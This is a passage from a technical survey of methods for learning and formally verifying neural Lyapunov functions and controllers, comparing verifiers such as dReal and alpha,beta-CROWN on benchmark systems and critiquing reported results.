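- wherever Ŵ(x) ≤ c₂ on the boundary of the box, the motion points inward.

Li and colleagues prove that trajectories then cannot leave either sublevel set, and that every trajectory from the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time. The smaller set serves as the core, but here its size is known because its level is part of the check. Their boundary condition is also less strict than Wang and Fazlyab's, because the certified region may touch the edge of the box if trajectories there move inward.

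For the double integrator, Wang and Fazlyab verified c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99. The inner set has an area of 0.038, or 0.014% of the estimated region of attraction. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the inner set takes up 0.025% of the estimated region. The criterion still proves only that trajectories enter the small inner set and stay there.

The check does not bound how long trajectories take to reach the inner set, but a stronger decrease condition does. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use one in their verification tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. They require the Lie derivative to be at most −κŴ(x) for a positive constant κ. Ŵ then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−κt), and a trajectory enters the inner set within log(c₂/c₁)/κ seconds. With the levels above and κ = 0.1, this bound is 46 seconds.

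### A faster verifier

Li and colleagues also replaced dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier designed for neural networks. Like dReal, it splits the state space into boxes, but it bounds an expression on each box by linear functions of the state instead of by constants, so terms that rise and fall together can partly cancel.

In the scalar example, dReal had to split the interval from 0.8 to 0.9. On this interval, −2x² lies below its tangent at 0.85, and 2x⁴ lies below the straight line through its endpoints. The sum of these two lines is at most −0.30, which proves that −2x² + 2x⁴ is negative on the interval without a split. The verifier can also process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

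α,β-CROWN could not previously handle the gradient in the Lie derivative, so Li and colleagues derived linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid. They also removed the need for bisection. When the verifier finds a violation, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state, and continues. Boxes that have already passed do not need another check, because the new levels demand less of them.

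They timed both solvers on networks that they had trained themselves:

| System | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
| Path tracking, large input limit | 114 s | 3.77 s |
| Path tracking, small input limit | 142 s | 3.67 s |
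| Pole on a cart | no answer | 76,443 s |

On systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast, cutting the Van der Pol check from almost eleven hours to four seconds. The check for the pole on a cart, which has four state variables, took 21 hours. For a planar quadrotor, which has six, Li and colleagues could verify only the thin band between the levels 0.20 and 0.21. This proves that trajectories cannot leave the inner set, but not that trajectories starting farther out ever reach it.

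### Error bounds and anchored networks

None of these checks measures how close a network is to the true solution of its equation. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, does this for the equation ∇V(x)·f(x) = −ω(x), where ω is a positive function of the state such as ‖x‖². Let V̂ be an approximate solution with V̂(0) = 0, and let r(x) = ∇V̂(x)·f(x) + ω(x) be its residual. Along a trajectory that converges to the origin, the error is the accumulated residual:

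V(x) − V̂(x) = ∫₀^∞ r(x(t)) dt

A small residual does not guarantee that this integral is small. For x′ = −x and any δ > 0, Liu constructs a residual that never exceeds δ in size but shrinks so slowly toward the origin that the integral is infinite. He therefore requires the residual to be small relative to ω. Suppose trajectories cannot leave some subset of the region of attraction. If |r(x)| ≤ ηω(x) throughout that subset for some η < 1, then |V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ ηV(x) there.

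This condition has to hold right up to the origin, where both sides vanish. Liu subtracts the constant and linear parts of V̂ at the origin and bounds the second derivatives of the residual inside a small ball, so the check leaves out no states. For a pendulum with a fixed linear controller, α,β-CROWN confirmed in 23 seconds an error of at most 0.16% for a network with 100 hidden units. With 800 units, the bound was 0.0018% and verification took 487 seconds.

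Wang and Fazlyab's choice of ω(x) = ‖x‖ rules out such a bound for a smooth network, even with a correct equilibrium. The network cannot reproduce the kink at the origin, so the residual is about as large as ‖x‖ or larger at some states arbitrarily close to the origin.

A proof of convergence to the origin itself needs a function that behaves correctly inside the ball. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, builds one from a simple function V₀ that is already known to be a Lyapunov function near the origin:

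Ŵ(x) = tanh(V₀(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0)))

When the linearised system is stable, V₀ can be a quadratic function. Ŵ is 0 at the origin and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights of N. Close to the origin, the exponential factor is nearly 1 and its effect on the Lie derivative shrinks faster than the contribution of V₀, so Ŵ, like V₀, decreases along trajectories there.

This holds up to a distance from the origin that depends on the weights. Liu gives explicit bounds that prove it inside a ball of a chosen radius. A solver then checks the decrease condition outside the ball and the boundary condition on the edge of the box. Together, the bounds and the solver's checks prove that every trajectory from the certified region converges to the origin. The method assumes that the origin is an equilibrium, so it could not certify the controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released.

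Liu applied it to systems with no controller to train. For a model of two connected electrical generators, dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds. For a system with ten state variables, he only tested about a million random states across the box. Roughly half lay in the candidate region and all of those passed, but neither solver could yet prove that every state in the region would pass.

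## Results on benchmark systems and what later methods achieved

Wang and Fazlyab tested their method mainly on four systems with two state variables and one control input, which had to stay between −1 and 1. They compared the certified regions with those of LQR on all four systems and with those of Neural Lyapunov Control on two.

### The four test systems

The paper gives these equations:

- double integrator: x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u
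- Van der Pol oscillator: x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ − μ(1 − x₁²)x₂ + u
- inverted pendulum: θ′ = ω and ω′ = (g/l)·sin θ − bω/(ml²) + u/(ml²)
- path-following bicycle: d′ = v·sin θ and θ′ = (v/l)·tan u − cos θ/(1 − d)

The angle θ is zero when the pendulum stands upright, ω is its angular velocity, and b is a friction coefficient. If m·g·l is below 1, the motor can lift the pendulum from any angle.

The bicycle has speed v, steering angle u and length l between its axles. It should follow a curved path, where d is its distance from the path and θ is its heading error. At the origin, where d and θ are both 0, the heading error changes at the rate (v/l)·tan u − 1. The bicycle therefore stays on the path only if the front wheel stays turned at the angle u* given by tan u* = l/v. A controller that outputs 0 at the origin steers the bicycle off the path.

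The signs printed for the Van der Pol oscillator may be a mistake, because Wang and Fazlyab's equations combine the first line of the usual form with the second line of the time-reversed form. The usual form, which Li and colleagues use, is x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ + μ(1 − x₁²)x₂ + u. Without control, its trajectories move away from the origin and settle on a closed orbit. Wang and colleagues, who studied disturbances, use the time-reversed form, which is x₁′ = −x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ − (1 − x₁²)x₂ before disturbances are added. In that form, the origin attracts every state inside the orbit.

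The choice changes how hard the test is. In the reversed system, states inside the orbit converge to the origin without any control. With the printed signs, the origin is unstable without control, and no allowed input can return the system to the origin if it starts at rest with x₁ > 1. Even with u = −1, x₂ grows there at a rate of at least x₁ − 1, which increases x₁ further.

### Settings and certified levels

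| System | Critic's hidden layers | Controller's hidden layers | α | c | Level of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 17.3 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Inverted pendulum | 20, 20 | 5, 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Path-following bicycle | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The last column was computed by inverting W = tanh(αV), which gives V = artanh(c)/α, and does not appear in the paper. If the critic were exact, the certified region of the double integrator would contain the states whose trajectories have a distance, integrated over time, of at most 17.3, such as an average distance of 1 over 17.3 seconds. The levels can't be used to rank the four controllers, because the state variables have different units and scales. Wang and Fazlyab also sampled the bicycle's states from a much smaller region than the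 double integrator's.

The share of the region of attraction that a level of V leaves out depends on how fast V rises near the boundary. For the scalar system x′ = −x + x³, where V(x) = artanh |x|, a level of 4.3 covers 99.97% of the region, while a level of 0.28 covers only 27.5%. All four values of c are round tenths, so slightly higher ones might also have passed the check. Li and colleagues later certified values of 0.98 or 0.99 on their systems with two state variables. For the same α, raising c from 0.7 to 0.99 triples the level of V.

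### The claim of regions two to four times as large

Wang and Fazlyab conclude that their certified region is 2 to 4 times larger than those of other methods in all the experiments. They plot the regions but do not tabulate the areas or state how they measured the factor.

The LQR baseline has a handicap. LQR assumes unlimited control, so Wang and Fazlyab certify it only on a sublevel set where its output never reaches the limit. The effect is easy to calculate for the double integrator, although they do not do so. If LQR minimises the integral of x₁² + x₂² + u², its controller and quadratic Lyapunov function are

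u = −x₁ − 1.73x₂ and xᵀPx, with P = [[1.73, 1], [1, 1.73]]

On the set where xᵀPx ≤ β, the largest value of u² is 1.73β, so u stays within its limit for β up to 0.577. At β = 0.577, the set is an ellipse of area π·0.577/√(det P) = 1.28 and extends only 0.71 from the origin along the position axis.

Outside the ellipse the controller need not fail. Suppose the motor simply clips its output to the range from −1 to 1. Let z = x₁ + √3·x₂, let s(z) be z clipped to that range, and let S(z) be the integral of s from 0 to z. The function

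L(x) = S(z) + x₂²/2

is positive away from the origin and grows without bound in every direction. Since u = −s(z), z changes at the rate x₂ − √3·s(z), and so

L′ = s(z)·(x₂ − √3·s(z)) − x₂·s(z) = −√3·s(z)²

L never increases, and its derivative is zero only where z = 0. A trajectory crosses that line immediately unless it is at the origin, the only point on the line where x₂ = 0. LaSalle's invariance principle, which extends Lyapunov's theorem to such cases, then implies that every trajectory converges to the origin. The clipped LQR controller therefore has the whole plane as its region of attraction. No learned controller can have a larger one, so the comparison on this system measures the method of certification rather than the quality of the controller.

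The baseline also depends heavily on the weights in LQR's cost. Raising the control penalty from u² to 100·u² makes the controller apply smaller inputs, so it reaches its limit much farther from the equilibrium, and the area of the certified ellipse grows from 1.28 to 65.

With equal weights, a region 2 to 4 times as large as the ellipse would have an area between 2.6 and 5.1, which is surprisingly small for a level of V = 17.3. If a cart starts at rest at position 5, accelerates toward the origin with full force until halfway, and then brakes with full force, its V is at most 16.2 (11.2 from position and 5 from velocity). With this controller and an exact critic, the sublevel set would therefore extend past position 5, seven times as far as the ellipse. Either the learned networks fall well short of this, or the LQR baseline used other weights, or the factor does not refer to area.

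Wang and Fazlyab compared their method with Neural Lyapunov Control only on the pendulum and the bicycle because the Neural Lyapunov Control code does not support the other two systems. The bicycle comparison is unsound because neither method's released controller outputs u* at the origin. The pendulum comparison is fairer, since the Neural Lyapunov Control code has the correct u* for the pendulum. It is also unclear whether the baseline controller had the same control limit. If it had none, the comparison favoured the baseline, and the reported gain would be more impressive. If the limit was added only after training, the baseline was at a disadvantage.

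### A test with three state variables

The preprint adds the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with a control input in each equation:

- x₁′ = 10(x₂ − x₁) + u₁
- x₂′ = (28 − x₃)x₁ − x₂ + u₂
- x₃′ = x₁x₂ − (8/3)x₃ + u₃

Each input could range from −10 to 10. Without control, the origin is unstable, and small deviations in the least stable direction double about every 0.06 seconds. Wang and Fazlyab verified the level c = 0.2 and plotted sampled trajectories under the learned controller. They skipped bisection here, so higher levels might also pass. They report no baseline for this system.

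### Larger regions and more state variables

Li and colleagues left both Wang and Fazlyab's method and Neural Lyapunov Control out of their numerical comparison because of the equilibrium flaw. They compared their own method with three that train controllers for discrete-time systems, by Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues. They ran each method five times per system and estimated the volume of the resulting region by sampling. The table shows the average volumes, with the best of the three baselines for each system:

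| System | State variables | Best baseline | Li and colleagues | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | formal |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | formal |
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | formal |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 2 | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | formal |
| Path tracking, large input limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122.0 | formal |
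| Path tracking, small input limit | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | formal |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | formal |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | search |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.17 billion | trajectories |

"Formal" means that α,β-CROWN proved the conditions throughout the region outside the small inner set. "Search" means that gradient ascent found no violation, though one may still exist. For the quadrotor with 12 state variables, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

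Li and colleagues summarise the gain as a factor of 5 to 150,000, but against the best baseline it is 2.3 for the double integrator, 2.9 for the Van der Pol oscillator and 3.8 for the pendulum with the small torque limit. The factor is 330 for the pole on a cart, but this comes from comparing their average with a baseline that succeeded in one run out of five.

Part of the gain comes from the growing training box, since the other methods keep theirs fixed. But volume can overstate the practical value of a larger region. For the pendulum with the large torque limit, one final box covered angles from −30 to 30 radians, more than nine full turns, and angular velocities from −120 to 120. A single turn of that box has an area of 1,508, so a region with an area of 2,946 must include some physical states more than once. For the double integrator, the region has a finite area of 302.5, although clipped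 LQR stabilises the entire plane.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. On the pole on a cart, they report these success rates:

| Training | Sampled trajectories converge | Search finds no violation | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
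| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first stage, which uses the Zubov loss and no counterexamples, is closest to Wang and Fazlyab's training. It produced a controller that worked in every simulated test, but never a Lyapunov function that passed the stricter checks. The same happened with the planar quadrotor, although the researchers did not attempt a full formal proof there. Random sampling, which Wang and Fazlyab use, failed even with the second stage added. These systems have four and six state variables, so the results do not contradict the successful checks on smaller systems. But they suggest that the original training scheme would not scale without changes to both the sampling and the final stage.

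Training took 22 minutes for the double integrator, nearly all of it in the first stage. It took almost five hours for the planar quadrotor, with about two thirds of that spent searching for counterexamples.

### Disturbances and model errors

Wang and Fazlyab named robustness to model errors as one of two directions for future work. Wang and colleagues replace the region of attraction with a robust one, the set of states from which the system converges under every disturbance δ(t) within known bounds. They define V(x) as the largest total squared distance that any such disturbance can cause, and set W = 1 − exp(−αV). Zubov's equation then becomes

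max over δ of [∇W(x)·f(x, δ) + α(1 − W(x))‖x‖²] = 0

Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first uses the current network for W to find the worst disturbance at each sampled state and simulates trajectories under it. It then fits the network to the simulated values and the equation. This resembles an actor-critic scheme with an adversarial actor, which selects disturbances to keep the system away from the origin.

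On the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, Wang and colleagues trained the network without the simulated values. The loss stayed low, but the network output 1 almost everywhere outside a small neighbourhood of the origin. The simulated values in Wang and Fazlyab's loss also help prevent this constant solution. When Wang and colleagues included the simulated values, the boundary of the learned region closely matched a finite-difference solution on a grid, both for the oscillator and for a pendulum with a fixed linear controller.

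They also tested ten equations of the form xᵢ′ = −xᵢ + δxᵢ², with the same δ between −1 and 1 in each. The exact robust region is the cube where every |xᵢ| < 1, which fills 1.7% of the training box. The learned region came close to it in the two-variable slice they plotted. The equations interact only through the shared disturbance, which makes the test easier than if the ten variables were directly coupled. Wang and colleagues do not train a controller, and they do not certify any of these regions because they run no solver. Their theory also requires the disturbance to vanish at the origin, which excludes a constant push such as steady wind.

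In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function. The disturbance is added to the dynamics, and its maximum size can depend on the state. They use Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by at most a known multiple of the change in input, and derive bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives. These bounds limit how much the Lie derivative can vary within a box, so the verifier can check larger boxes at once. They tested the method in simulations of six systems.

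### Discrete time

The other planned extension was to discrete-time systems, x_{k+1} = f(x_k), which suit digital controllers that act at fixed intervals. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, derive a Zubov equation for such systems that also handles forbidden states, such as obstacles. Their V is the sum of γ(x_k)·a(x_k) along the trajectory, where a(x) grows like the squared distance from the origin and γ(x) goes to infinity as x approaches a forbidden state. A trajectory that enters a forbidden state therefore has an infinite V, even if it later converges.

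The first term of the sum belongs to the current state and the rest to the next one, so V(x) = γ(x)a(x) + V(f(x)). With W = 1 − exp(−V), this becomes

1 − W(x) = exp(−γ(x)a(x)) · (1 − W(f(x)))

Because the equation contains no gradient, a verifier only has to compare W at two successive states, and can avoid the product of gradient and dynamics that Li and colleagues found hard to bound in continuous time. The boundary check needs more care because a discrete trajectory can jump out of a box without touching its edge. The verifier must confirm that, for every state in the region, the next state lies in the box.

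Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) add disturbances in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*. They define V on sets of states instead of single states, because different disturbances lead from one state to different next states. When the possible next states form a box, they feed the box's center and half-widths to the network. To estimate V for training, they simulate 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences from each sampled state.

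Their certificate covers the neighborhood of the origin too, with no ball excluded. They start with a small ellipse on which a quadratic Lyapunov function proves convergence, and enlarge it as far as the verifier can confirm. They then check that the network's value falls at every step in a band around an inner sublevel set, which lies wholly inside the ellipse. Trajectories that start in the band therefore enter the ellipse and converge to the origin.

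Serry and colleagues compared these networks on three examples with networks trained on the same systems without disturbances. When the check also ignored disturbances, the networks trained without them certified larger regions. When the check included disturbances, those networks failed on two examples, a model of two connected electrical generators and a rotating rod with an uncertain pivot. The networks trained with disturbances passed on all three and gave the largest regions. The enlarged ellipses still gave reasonable regions in every case and required much less computation. For the generators, computing the training values took 278 seconds with disturbances and 1.9 seconds without.

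The rod has a fixed linear controller and the other systems have none, so these tests do not involve learning a controller, which is the actor's role in Wang and Fazlyab's method. *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (2026) comes closer to their problem because it studies discrete-time systems with limited inputs. A stabilisation domain is the set of states from which some sequence of allowed inputs leads to the equilibrium. No controller's region of attraction can be larger than this set, so a good estimate of it would show how much a learned controller could still improve.
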